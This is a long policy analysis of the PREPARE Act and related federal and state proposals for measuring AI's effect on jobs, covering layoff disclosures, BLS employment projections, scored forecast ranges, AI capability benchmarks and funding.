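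Another problem is deciding what counts as a layoff caused by AI. A company may cut jobs because AI now does the work, because it expects AI to do the work soon, because it needs the money for data centers, or because its customers have switched to an AI product. The phrase "substantial factor" could cover all of these reasons. The differences matter to workers, because a programmer laid off to free up money for data centers can look for similar work elsewhere, but one whose work AI has taken over may need to change occupation.

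Rogers told the subcommittee that she expected employers to interpret "substantial factor" differently, even when acting in good faith, because no agreed definition links a particular business decision to a particular use of automation. Without one, she wrote, there could be "thousands of differing interpretations", and the employers' statements could not be combined into reliable national or regional data.

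She wanted the Labor Department's guidance to refer employers to the official classification of occupations and to O*NET's lists of tasks and skills. An insurer might then state in its notice that AI had taken over certain listed tasks of claims clerks, and analysts could compare the notice with those from other insurers and check it against wage records. That would be a clear improvement, since section 204's four items don't include the occupation of the people losing their jobs.

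It would not settle the percentage, however, because the classifications describe jobs, not the reasons for cutting them. For that, the guidance would need to set the same calculation for every employer, such as counting only the layoffs they would not have made without AI, which gives 64 in the example. Employers would still have to guess how many workers they would have needed without AI, but they would all be trying to answer the same question.

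### What employers have said so far

Employers already give reasons for job cuts in two very different settings, and the results don't look alike.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 percent of the total, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Total announced cuts rose 71 percent from October to November, to more than 75,000. The firm's Andy Challenger said that AI had returned as a major reason after three quiet months, and that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing it.

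In 2025, New York State's Labor Department changed its WARN form, a legal document, to require businesses to disclose whether a layoff was related to AI. Giella reported on 3 December 2026 that no notice had cited AI in the year since the change. If AI were a factor in one layoff in 20 and employers reported it accurately, the chance that none of 100 notices would mention it would be less than 1 percent. Some AI-related layoffs probably went unreported, but the count can't show how many or whether anyone meant to conceal them.

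An executive who announces layoffs to investors has good reasons to exaggerate AI's role. Job cuts sound like progress when attributed to new technology, but like a mistake when attributed to weak sales or overhiring. A company that sells AI can also present its own layoffs as proof that its product works.

The same company has reasons to say less in a notice to its workers, their union and the mayor. Admitting that software replaced people could anger employees and customers and complicate negotiations with the union. A cautious lawyer would probably advise leaving out anything the form doesn't clearly require. So the two records could describe the same layoffs differently without anyone telling an outright lie.

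Neither record is a good measure of how many jobs AI has eliminated. Companies may carry out an announced cut over several years, partly by not replacing people who leave, or may never complete it. Rogers warned the senators against inferring much from announcements by Amazon, Meta and other big technology firms, which are investing enormous sums in AI. Some of their layoffs may be helping to pay for AI instead of resulting from it. American employers also lay off or discharge well over a million people in a typical month, so the 142,393 AI cuts announced in 11 months are equivalent to only roughly 1 percent of all layoffs and discharges over that length of time.

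### The states go further

California will require more than New York does. SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, adds disclosures to the state's layoff notices when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. In California's version of the WARN Act, "termination" means ending all or most of a workplace's operations, so the law covers shutdowns that section 204 would miss. SB 951 leaves the state's existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

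The law takes effect in July 2027. It will require California's Employment Development Department to publish a statewide summary of the reported job losses every quarter. The PREPARE Act does not assign anyone to add up the losses. Connecticut passed its own law in 2026. Since October, employers there have had to address in their layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change, Giella reported.

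New York's legislature has also approved a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, whether or not they lay anyone off, according to the Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal a hiring slowdown that layoff notices would not show. But the bill needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, and *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still urging her to act in early September.

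Employers' advisers have complained that the rules are unclear. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". He would like a national standard. Rogers's objection is similar, and the state laws strengthen it. A company with layoffs in New York, California and Connecticut may soon have to answer three different questions about AI, and section 204 would add a fourth without replacing the others.

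Small businesses worry instead that lawmakers will generalize from a few giant companies. Rogers cited a survey by the National Federation of Independent Business, a small-business group, in which 98 percent of small employers using AI reported no change in their number of employees. Most small firms have fewer than 100 employees, so the WARN Act doesn't apply to them. Section 204 would therefore hardly burden them, but it would also provide almost no information about them.

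### Regular reports instead of notices

Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, who led the March letter to the statistical agencies, have proposed broader disclosure. Their *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), S. 3108, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Secretary, through BLS, within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The secretary would have 180 days after enactment to decide which privately held companies must also report, based on factors such as workforce size.

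In each report, the employer would give the number of people it had laid off, hired or begun to retrain because of AI, and the number of recently occupied positions it had decided not to fill because AI had taken over the work. The employer that let 35 people leave each quarter would therefore have to report those vacancies if it left them unfilled because of AI. BLS would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of each quarter's end, and analyze the net effect twice a year.

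| | Section 204 of the PREPARE Act | Hawley-Warner bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Businesses that owe a WARN notice for a mass layoff | Public companies, federal agencies and some private companies |
| When | About 60 days before the layoff | Every quarter |
| Layoffs covered | Mass layoffs only | Layoffs of any size |
| Unfilled vacancies | Not covered | Covered, if someone recently held the job |
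| New jobs due to AI | Not covered | Covered |
| Who receives the report | Workers or their union, the state and the local government | The Labor Secretary, through BLS |
| National publication | None required | Quarterly, on the BLS website |

The Hawley-Warner bill would produce much better national data than section 204. Its test is also stricter, counting a layoff only if it was "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the work. Layoffs made to pay for data centers would not count. But workers would get no information from the bill before they lost their jobs, so it would not fully replace section 204.

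The bill's vacancy count would still miss part of the slowdown in hiring. If a growing accounting firm used AI instead of creating 50 new junior jobs, it would have nothing to report, because nobody held those jobs in the previous quarter. Companies would have to report their industry but not the occupations or ages of the people affected, which researchers need to study young workers. The bill also contains no penalty for failing to report. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* cites experts who warn that unclear definitions and vague corporate language could make the bill hard to enforce.

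The Hawley-Warner bill would also burden businesses more than Section 204, which adds a few lines to a document that employers already have to write. Under the bill, a retailer with 100,000 employees would have to decide every three months which of thousands of departures, vacancies and new hires were substantially due to AI. Many managers would probably estimate, and some would report zero because it is easiest.

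Warner argued that good policy depends on good data, according to the Office of Senator Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). Hickenlooper defends the PREPARE Act in much the same way. Hawley made a more alarming case for the bill, citing projections that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years, far beyond anything in the data so far.

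The Senate referred the bill to the HELP Committee on 5 November 2025. It was still there at the start of September 2026, according to PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version, also called the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), on 18 June. Both bills face the same January deadline as the PREPARE Act.

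Making companies' answers public would help Hassan's aim of accountability but might make the answers less accurate. The Hawley-Warner bill calls for confidentiality procedures only for privately held companies, so BLS might have to post figures that identify public companies. Those companies would then have the same reasons to slant their answers as they now have to slant their announcements and notices. The senators' March letter proposed asking about AI-related layoffs in JOLTS instead, where BLS keeps each employer's answers confidential. A manager would still have to choose between 44 and 56 percent, but investors, unions and mayors would not see the answer.

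## How would the bill forecast AI's effect on occupations?

Section 301 of the PREPARE Act would have the Labor Department publish a yearly forecast for at least 15 occupations. Each forecast would give a range of likely employment two, four and eight years ahead, and the department would later publish a score showing how good the range had been. BLS now publishes a single number for each occupation's employment ten years ahead. The ranges would be more useful, but they would cover everything that might change an occupation's total employment, so they would not isolate AI's effect or show whether beginners could still get hired.

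### How BLS projects employment now

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has used the same basic method to project employment since the late 1970s, according to the handbook for its *Employment Projections*. BLS projects the size of the labor force and the economy, then how much each industry will produce, then how many workers each industry will need to produce it. Finally, it divides those workers among occupations using the National Employment Matrix, a table of each industry's mix of jobs.

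New technology can change the projections by letting an industry produce more with fewer workers and by changing its mix of occupations, according to *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Suppose the insurance industry employs a million people, 100,000 of them in claims. If BLS expects output to grow by 20 percent and output per worker by 15 percent, the industry will need about 1,043,000 people (1,000,000 × 1.20 ÷ 1.15). If software also cuts the claims share from 10 to 8 percent, claims employment falls to about 83,000, even though the industry's total employment grows.

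The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics released its latest *Employment Projections* on 27 August 2026. It projected 5.9 million more jobs in 2035 than in 2025, an increase of 3.5 percent. It expects AI to contribute to both a 4.0 percent fall in office and administrative jobs, a loss of 752,100, and a 7.3 percent rise in computer and mathematical jobs.

BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, so its method can't project that AI will raise unemployment. It also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the model would project more output and the same number of jobs. Uneven gains would change the industry projections, but BLS says it has no data from which to estimate those gains. It also says its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than in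 the past.

That is a serious limitation because students, career counselors and state agencies use the BLS projections to decide which jobs are worth training for. BLS describes them as a scenario rather than a forecast, but someone choosing a course will probably treat them as a forecast.

### How BLS allows for AI

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts its figures for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence that a technology will affect them. The BLS poster *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment* explains that, for AI, staff used published exposure scores to choose which occupations to study and then made conservative changes to the matrix. For the newest projections, they read research, interviewed experts and considered AI agents as well as chatbots. Most of the resulting changes were in computing, the arts and media, business administration and law, according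 to the BLS factsheet *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) illustrates the approach with two older technologies. In the 2010s, many people expected self-driving trucks to replace drivers. BLS made no adjustment because it thought the timing was too uncertain, and the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023. The effect of digital cameras was clearer, so BLS projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014, even though the data did not yet show a decline.

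Photo processing employment actually fell 67 percent, from 86,300 workers to 28,800. BLS correctly projected a decline, but about 37,000 more jobs disappeared than it had projected. Its caution helped it avoid a false alarm about truck drivers, but also led it to project only a moderate decline in photo processing.

The adjustments for AI have also been moderate so far. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) expected employment to fall by 5.5 percent, or 153,700 jobs, for customer service representatives and by 5.1 percent for claims adjusters, and to stay almost unchanged for paralegals. Machovec and colleagues reported that BLS had projected 17.1 percent growth for personal financial advisors from 2023 to 2033, although apps already compete with them. BLS reasoned that the population is aging and older people rarely use such apps. In one survey, only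 5.9 percent of the apps' users were in their sixties or older.

That argument is sensible, but it depends on today's 55-year-olds becoming as wary of automated advice as today's 70-year-olds are. A single projected number doesn't show how much the forecast would change if they don't.

In August 2026 BLS also began publishing a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI, from "low" to "very high". The ratings combine five outside measures, three of what AI could do and two, including Anthropic's, of what people use it for. Customer service representatives and personal financial advisors both rate "very high", though BLS has projected decline for the first and fast growth for the second. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* warns that a rating is not a forecast of jobs or pay. The three measures of what AI could do are also badly out of date,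 because they are based on the AI of mid-2023 or earlier.

The projections also don't show how much of a change is due to AI. TechInformed reported that BLS expects employment to fall by 34 percent for word processors and typists and by 26 percent for data entry keyers by 2035. Both occupations would probably be shrinking even without language models. BLS warns that its projections combine all causes and that nobody can use them to isolate the effect of one.

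### How accurate have the projections been?

In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compared its 2014 projections with actual employment in 2024. It had correctly projected whether employment would grow or shrink for 86 percent of occupational groups. But only four of the 22 major groups shrank, so predicting growth for all of them would have been right 82 percent of the time. BLS had projected average growth of 6.5 percent across occupations, and the actual figure was 12.9 percent. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the Great Recession and the pandemic.

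BLS also uses a harder test, which removes the error in total employment. It compares its projections with a "naive" model that assumes every occupation will keep the same share of all jobs. For detailed occupations, the gaps between projected and actual shares added up to 19.6 percentage points for BLS and 21.1 for the naive model, so BLS's error was about 7 percent smaller. BLS was closer for 475 occupations and the naive model for 345.

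BLS did better than the naive model on office and administrative work, with an error of 1.44 points against 2.07. It did worse on healthcare support, where the naive model was almost exactly right. The previous edition of the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covered 2012 to 2022, found an even smaller advantage for BLS on detailed occupations, with an error of 17.1 points against 17.8.

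*The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal 1999) looked back over 50 years and found that BLS had projected broad occupational trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate. A lack of competitors may be one reason. *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005) noted that no other organization had made comparable projections for 2000, and BLS says that every comparable occupational projection today derives in some way from its own.

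### Ranges instead of single numbers

Section 301 of the U.S. Senate bill would give the Labor Secretary 240 days after enactment to choose at least 15 occupations for the forecasts, and would require the secretary to update the list at least every two years. The secretary would consider how much AI might change demand for each occupation, how many people work in it, and whether a forecast would help decide who gets training money. The first report would be due six months after the list, with a new one at least every year. BLS could make the forecasts, or the secretary could assign them to someone else, such as the head of the new Research Hub.

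Each forecast would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, which means the forecaster sees a 60 percent chance that employment will end up inside the range, a 20 percent chance that it will end up below, and a 20 percent chance that it will end up above. The bottom of the range is therefore not the worst case. If the forecaster is right about the uncertainty, about six occupations in 15 should end up outside their ranges. The secretary could approve a different range if the forecaster asked for one and explained why.

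With a range, BLS could have forecast in 2004 that there would be between 25,000 and 75,000 jobs for photographic process workers in 2014. That would have warned students that the occupation might nearly vanish, without claiming to know that it would. The shorter periods would also help someone starting a two-year course, who now has no national figure for the year they finish because BLS makes only ten-year projections and publishes nothing for the years in between.

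The forecaster would have to publish its data sources, assumptions and methods, along with the most important gaps in the data and disagreements among analysts. The bill would also allow, but not require, conditional forecasts, such as how many paralegals would be employed if most law firms adopted AI agents and how many if few did. These forecasts would come closest to showing the effect of AI itself.

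The bill would require a comparison with at least one benchmark forecast, which could be an extension of past trends or the output of a language model. Asking a language model for 45 ranges (15 occupations, three periods each) would cost very little. If its ranges were better than the official ones for several years, the Labor Department would have good reason to use them. But the forecaster could choose a benchmark that is easy to beat. The bill would be stronger if it required BLS's naive model as one of the benchmarks.

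### Scoring the forecasts

Without scores, a forecaster could publish ranges so wide that they were almost never wrong. Section 301 would therefore require a "proper scoring rule", which gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they really believe. The bill doesn't specify which rule to use, but a common choice for ranges is the interval score. For a 60 percent range, this is the width of the range plus, if the outcome falls outside it, five times the distance by which it misses. Lower scores are better.

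Suppose an occupation has a million workers. The official forecast is 950,000 to 1,050,000, and a language model's is 850,000 to 1,100,000. If 900,000 jobs remain, the scores are:

- official forecast: a width of 100,000 plus 5 × 50,000 for the miss, or 350,000
- language model: a width of 250,000 and no miss, or 250,000

The language model wins because the official forecast was too confident. If a million jobs had remained, the official forecast would have won by 100,000 to 250,000. One result is therefore weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

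Because the score multiplies any miss by five, forecasters do best on average by reporting their honest range. Lowering the bottom of the range by 1,000 jobs always adds 1,000 to the score for the extra width. If employment ends up below the range, the change also reduces the miss by 1,000, which takes 5,000 off the score. On average, lowering the bottom improves the score only while the chance of such a miss is greater than one in five. The best bottom is therefore the 20th percentile, where the range should start under the bill. By the same reasoning, the best top is the 80th percentile.

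Scores measured in number of jobs would mostly reflect the largest occupations. There are about 2.8 million customer service representatives and 12,000 credit authorizers, checkers and clerks, so a small percentage error for the first group would outweigh a completely wrong forecast for the second. The department could fix this by dividing each score by the occupation's current employment.

The bill also requires a check of calibration, or whether 60 percent ranges contain the outcome about 60 percent of the time. Fifteen occupations are too few to establish this in one round. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's ranges would contain the outcome for nine occupations on average, and for seven to 11 in about 81 percent of rounds. An overconfident forecaster, whose ranges contain the outcome only 40 percent of the time, would still get seven or more right in about 39 percent of rounds, so a result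 of seven or eight would fit either forecaster.

Those figures treat the occupations as independent, which they aren't. If AI improved faster than the forecaster expected, employment of claims adjusters, paralegals and customer service representatives might all fall below their ranges, so one mistake about AI would count three times in the score. Forecasting 100 occupations would help, especially if some of them, such as firefighters, had little to do with AI.

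The ranges would exclude the effects of future recessions, wars, pandemics and other sudden shocks unrelated to AI's economic effects. If one of these distorted the results, the secretary would have to try to adjust the scores and explain how. It makes sense not to penalize a forecaster for failing to predict a pandemic, but the effects of a recession can be hard to separate from those of AI. For example, an insurer might lay off claims staff in a recession and install AI instead of rehiring them when business recovers. Nobody could say with confidence how many of those jobs the recession eliminated. The secretary would also be adjusting the score of a forecaster inside the same department. Publishing both the original and adjusted scores would let outsiders judge the changes, but the bill doesn't explicitly require it.

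### When would the scores arrive?

The duty to publish forecasts would end five years after enactment, and the duty to score them after ten. If the bill became law at the start of January 2027 and the department met each deadline just in time, the schedule would look like this:

| Report | 2-year period ends | 4-year period ends | 8-year period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2028 | February 2030 | February 2032 | February 2036 |
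| February 2029 | February 2031 | February 2033 | February 2037 |
| February 2030 | February 2032 | February 2034 | February 2038 |
| February 2031 | February 2033 | February 2035 | February 2039 |

Scoring would end in January 2037, so only the first report's eight-year forecasts could be scored under the law. Each report would cover 15 occupations, so these make up 15 of the 60 eight-year forecasts.

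Even those 15 might go unscored because the official figures could arrive too late. BLS published its 2025 employment figures for the projections in August 2026. On that schedule, it would publish the 2035 figures in August 2036, just early enough, and the 2036 figures in August 2037, seven months too late. The department would have to decide which year's figures to use as the outcome for a period that ends in February 2036.

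Extending the scoring duty from ten years to 15 would solve this with little work, since scoring means comparing old forecast ranges with new data. Outside researchers could also calculate the scores themselves if someone kept the forecasts after the duty to maintain a public archive ended, which would also happen at ten years.

Changes to the occupational classification could cause problems much sooner, because agencies plan to revise it in 2028, the year of the first report. After an earlier revision, the Bureau of Labor Statistics evaluated some sets of projections without checking the occupational figures. It has since improved its method. Its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* explains that for the 2014–24 check, the bureau converted the old categories into the new ones by combining some occupations and splitting others based on their past employment. But if the 2028 revision divided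 customer service representatives into people who answer calls and people who supervise AI systems, past employment would be a poor guide to the split. The forecaster could avoid some of this problem by stating in advance which new categories would count.

### A contest for outside forecasters

Section 302 would produce results much faster. The National Science Foundation would run a recurring contest with cash prizes for forecasts about AI and jobs. It would release new questions and score finished ones at least every six months. Questions could cover AI's scores on benchmarks, the share of firms using AI, employment in particular occupations, or reports of AI-related layoffs. American citizens, permanent residents and companies based in the United States could win prizes, but federal employees forecasting as part of their jobs could not.

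Such a contest could quickly show who forecasts the spread of AI well. It would be a weaker test of who can forecast employment eight years ahead, because someone who correctly predicts the results of next spring's Census survey may not be able to predict how law firms will be organized in 2036. The foundation would have to report each year on whether the contest's results would inform federal forecasts or policy.

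The contest questions would need careful drafting. The share of firms reporting AI use jumped in November 2025 because the Census Bureau had reworded its survey question, so a contest on that figure would have rewarded people for guessing that the Bureau would change the wording. Organizers can say in advance that they will cancel a contest question if the survey wording changes.

Prizes can also weaken the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper scoring rule creates. If 500 people enter and only the best score wins money, an honest, cautious forecast is unlikely to come first, so contestants would do better to make extreme forecasts and hope to be lucky. The foundation could reduce this problem by spreading the money over many contestants and adding up scores over many questions. The bill would also allow prizes for the best explanations, which may be more useful to BLS than a slightly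 more accurate number.

### Measuring what AI can do

Section 201 would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to start a prize competition within 270 days. The competition would seek benchmarks of AI's ability to automate tasks or help people do them, mainly to improve forecasts of AI's effects on workers. A benchmark here is a standard set of tasks with a method for grading the results. NIST could also award grants to build and maintain the benchmarks, train graders, and check whether different graders reach the same verdict.

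Private organizations have already built tests of this kind. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, uses work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare an AI system's work with an expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the expert in just under half the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, uses whole freelance projects, such as designing a game or an architectural plan. The best AI agent at its launch completed 2.5 percent of them to an acceptable standard.

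Those first scores are too old to describe current models. But the gap between them, in the same autumn, shows how much the results depend on the work tested. In GDPval, someone has already defined the task and gathered the files. A freelance project can take days and involve many steps, any of which can spoil the result. A forecaster using only the first test might have expected rapid job losses, and one using only the second almost none.

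Tests also become less useful as models improve. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a GDPval score of about 71 percent for a newer model. Once most models score close to 100 percent, a test can no longer show which is better or how quickly they are improving. Models can also score well because the answers were in their training data. The bill would tell NIST to try to avoid both problems. NIST could keep the tasks secret and include projects too long for any current system to finish.

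Good benchmarks could directly improve BLS's exposure ratings. For claims adjusters, BLS could use the previous month's test results on claims work instead of asking what a 2023 model could do. To forecast employment, BLS would also have to estimate how many insurers will buy the AI system, what it will cost, and whether cheaper claims handling will lead people to make more claims.

### From forecasts to training money

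Each state already uses BLS's projections to prepare its own, which influence its list of in-demand occupations, and these lists steer federal training money. Oregon has built BLS's research on AI into its projections for 2024 to 2034 (Cunningham 2026, *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*). The Arizona Commerce Authority applies BLS's national estimates of how the mix of occupations in each industry will change. An error in BLS's projection for an occupation such as paralegals may therefore be repeated in many states' projections at once.

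Section 403 would require states and local workforce boards to consider the new forecasts when they update their lists. The duty would start within a year of enactment and last for another four years. They would not have to follow the forecasts, which is useful because a national range may not suit a town with one large call center. The Labor Department would give them guidance on using the forecasts.

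Rogers's warning that a federal forecasting error becomes "a misallocated training dollar" applies whether the job forecast is too high or too low. A state might pay for a two-year course in an occupation that is about to shrink, or drop a course because of predicted AI job losses that never happen. A state that believed the predictions about self-driving trucks might have made the second mistake.

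Forecast ranges could help boards decide which training to fund, if boards used them well. Suppose the four-year forecast for paralegals ran from a 20 percent decline to 10 percent growth. A board could pay for short courses now and wait for the next report before committing to longer ones. But an in-demand list either includes an occupation or leaves it out. A board that reduced the range to its midpoint, a 5 percent decline, would lose most of the forecast's useful information, including the chance that the occupation would grow or shrink much faster.

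Section 401 would give the Labor Department two years to report on how it will use the new data, benchmarks and forecasts to award training grants and measure their results. On the schedule above, that report would be due in January 2029, more than a year before the first two-year forecasts could be scored. The first scores might come in late 2030. States would then have only about a year to use them before their duty to consider the forecasts ended. The department should probably give the forecasts little weight in grant decisions until the first scores are out.

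Total employment is also an incomplete guide for people in training, because most of them are looking for a first job in the occupation. At the ADP firms, total employment in the most exposed occupations grew after late 2022, while young workers' employment in them fell. An accurate forecast of total employment could therefore have led young people into occupations that were employing fewer of them. Employers in a shrinking occupation can also hire many people to replace those who leave. The bill would let the forecaster add supplementary forecasts, and an obvious one would be how many people without experience employers will hire.

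Rogers's own remedy was for Congress to direct BLS toward using O*NET and more frequent employer surveys to analyze tasks and skills, alongside its projections for whole occupations. This analysis could be more useful than a jobs forecast to a college designing a course. If AI will soon do most of a law firm's document review but little of its client work, the college can change what it teaches paralegals without knowing how many there will be.

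BLS could publish forecasts about tasks today, but neither Congress nor the colleges would have a good way to tell whether they had come true. BLS can count paralegals in 2030, but no federal series records how many hours they spend reviewing documents. The bill's new survey questions about tasks might eventually provide such a series, if the agencies asked them the same way every year. Rogers would also have the Research Hub develop a standard questionnaire on how employers use AI and which skills they look for.

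## Who would do the work, and is there money for it?

The Labor Department would do most of the work, with help from up to 20 temporary experts and a research hub it has already set up without the bill. As introduced, the PREPARE Act would authorize $53.5 million over five fiscal years, about a third of it for forecasts. It would authorize no new money for the survey questions or the figures on moves between occupations. BLS and the Census Bureau would have to pay for those from their existing budgets, and BLS is already cutting back.

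### A hub that already exists

The Trump administration called for the hub in America's AI Action Plan, its July 2025 AI strategy. It directed the Labor Department to run the hub with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP. According to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026), the hub was to produce recurring analyses, plan for a range of possible AI effects, and inform workforce and education policy.

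Section 103 of the bill repeats these tasks almost word for word. Husted has said he sees the bill as an extension of the Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *Labor-focused Senate bill seeks better data on AI’s workforce impact* (2025). The Labor Secretary would have to establish the Research Hub within 90 days of enactment, and the requirement would end after four years.

The Department of Labor originally planned to launch its hub in January, according to its article *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America’s workforce*. In late April 2026 its chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, was still promising a launch in "the coming months". By 10 July the hub had a web page, *AI workforce hub*, which named 41 founding partners that had promised to share data and insights. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Walmart and LinkedIn, but not ADP or Anthropic,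 whose records underlie much of the research on young workers. The list also includes no labor unions, although Stockton had called them a "really important stakeholder".

In July the page described what the hub would study but contained no analyses. Keith Sonderling, the acting Labor Secretary, said in late August that the department had signed agreements with many technology companies and would make the findings public, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). "The government does not have the data," he said. The department has been quicker to publish advice. In February it released a framework for teaching workers about AI, and Sonderling later said the framework would be part of the hub, according to GovCIO's *Labor Department’s New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI*.

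The bill would therefore give the hub little new work but make it harder to close. A future Labor Secretary could close the existing hub at any time, but under section 103, closing it within the first four years would take an act of Congress. If the secretary had asked the hub to make the employment forecasts, it could still close a year before the duty to publish them ended.

Other federal agencies, states and private companies could lend staff to the Hub, with or without repayment. An AI company could therefore pay the salary of someone working at the Hub, which would study whether AI eliminates jobs. That person might know far more than any civil servant about how the company's customers use AI, but should probably not work on studies of those customers' layoffs.

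### Advice from people who disagree

Section 101 would make the Labor Department ask for advice on how to carry out the bill. The department would have to publish a request for comments within 45 days of enactment, accept comments for 60 days, and post them by day 120. It would hold a workshop by day 180 and report to Congress within 45 days after that. It would then hold at least one workshop every fiscal year until five years after enactment.

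The first workshop would bring together economists, AI experts, unions, people who run forecasting contests, and officials who give or receive training grants. The secretary would have to invite experts with "materially different perspectives" on questions such as how much AI will affect demand for workers, and how fast. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* reports that some economists foresee little change in employment soon, while others, along with several leading AI developers, warn that large effects are possible within one to five years.

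Participants wouldn't have to settle this. They would try to rank proposals for new data by how much policymakers would learn from each. Suppose one economist thinks firms that adopt AI will keep hiring graduates and another thinks they will stop, but both expect total employment to grow by about 1 percent next year. The monthly jobs report can't show which is right. Figures on hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds at firms that use AI could, so they should rank higher. The report to Congress would have to list at least five datasets, benchmarks or analyses that agencies could produce within two years at a reasonable cost.

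The workshop would also include an exercise in criticizing BLS's assumptions about AI, which could help the agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that BLS plan how to fill gaps in its regular outside advice, but BLS pointed to its existing channels and did not commit to a plan, according to Legis1, a site that covers Congress.

The timetable is tight. The workshop report could arrive on day 225, just 15 days before the secretary would have to publish the list of occupations to forecast. The Hub would have to open on day 90, before the department finished collecting comments.

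### Up to 20 experts

Section 102 would let the labor secretary hire specialists in AI, data science and related fields without the usual federal hiring process. No more than 20 could serve at once. Each could stay for up to two years, and for up to two more if the secretary certified to Congress and the president that the person was still highly valuable. The power to appoint people or extend their terms would end four years after enactment, but anyone already serving could finish their term.

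Basic pay could reach the top of the federal government's general pay scale, roughly $160,000 a year. The secretary could add bonuses if total pay stayed at or below the vice president's. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, so the department would mostly have to attract people, such as academics on leave, who wanted the work for other reasons.

The bill would authorize $6 million for these experts. If each cost $250,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for 20 people for about 14 months, or 12 people for two years. The secretary could add money from elsewhere in the department.

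BLS has employed roughly 2,000 people in recent years, so losing another 1 percent of its staff would cancel out the gain. The Census Bureau would not get this hiring power, although it would handle three of the five surveys and Banks wanted more expertise at both agencies.

### Adding up the money

The amounts below come from the bill's text in AGORA and cover fiscal years 2026 to 2030.

| Section | Purpose | Authorized, $ million |
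|---|---|---|
| 101 | Comments and workshops | 2.0 |
| 102 | Temporary experts | 6.0 |
| 201 | Benchmarks of what AI can do | 7.0 |
| 202 | Data from companies | 7.0 |
| 301 | Employment forecasts | 18.0 |
| 302 | Forecasting contest | 6.0 |
| 401 | Report on using the data for training grants | 0.5 |
| 402 | Study of help for displaced workers | 1.0 |
| 403 | Help for states with in-demand occupation lists | 3.0 |
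| 404 | Data standards | 3.0 |
| | **Total** | **53.5** |
| 103, 104 and 203 | Research Hub, job-moves pilot and researcher access, survey questions | No new money |

The total averages $10.7 million a year. Congress gave BLS about $700 million in fiscal year 2024, so even if BLS got all of the bill's money, its budget would grow by only about 1.5 percent. But $13 million of the total is for NIST's benchmarks and the National Science Foundation's contest, and none is set aside for the Census Bureau.

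An authorization approves spending up to a certain amount, but the agency can't spend anything until Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations law. Congress often provides less than it authorized. For example, a 2022 law authorized more than $15 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, and Congress appropriated about $9 billion. If the PREPARE Act passed and no appropriation followed, the Labor Department would have to meet the bill's deadlines with its existing resources.

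The first of the five fiscal years ended on 30 September 2026, before the bill had left committee. If the bill became law in January 2027, the authorization would cover less than four years. The last yearly forecast, due in February 2031, and most of the scoring would come after the authorization ended. Congress would have to decide later whether to fund that work.

The ban on new money for the Hub, the pilot and the survey questions means only that this bill doesn't authorize any. A later Congress could raise the agencies' general budgets and let them use the increase for AI questions. Until then, the Hub would use money meant for other things. Section 103 would let the secretary pay for it from funds for training programs or for research on employment, including funds that Congress had given to BLS. Hiring more analysts for the Hub could therefore leave BLS with fewer.

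Rogers thought even the best-funded part of the bill had too little money. Based on her experience with similar projects, she doubted that the money for forecasts would speed up BLS's forecasting much, and she told the senators to treat it as "a floor rather than an adequate ceiling".

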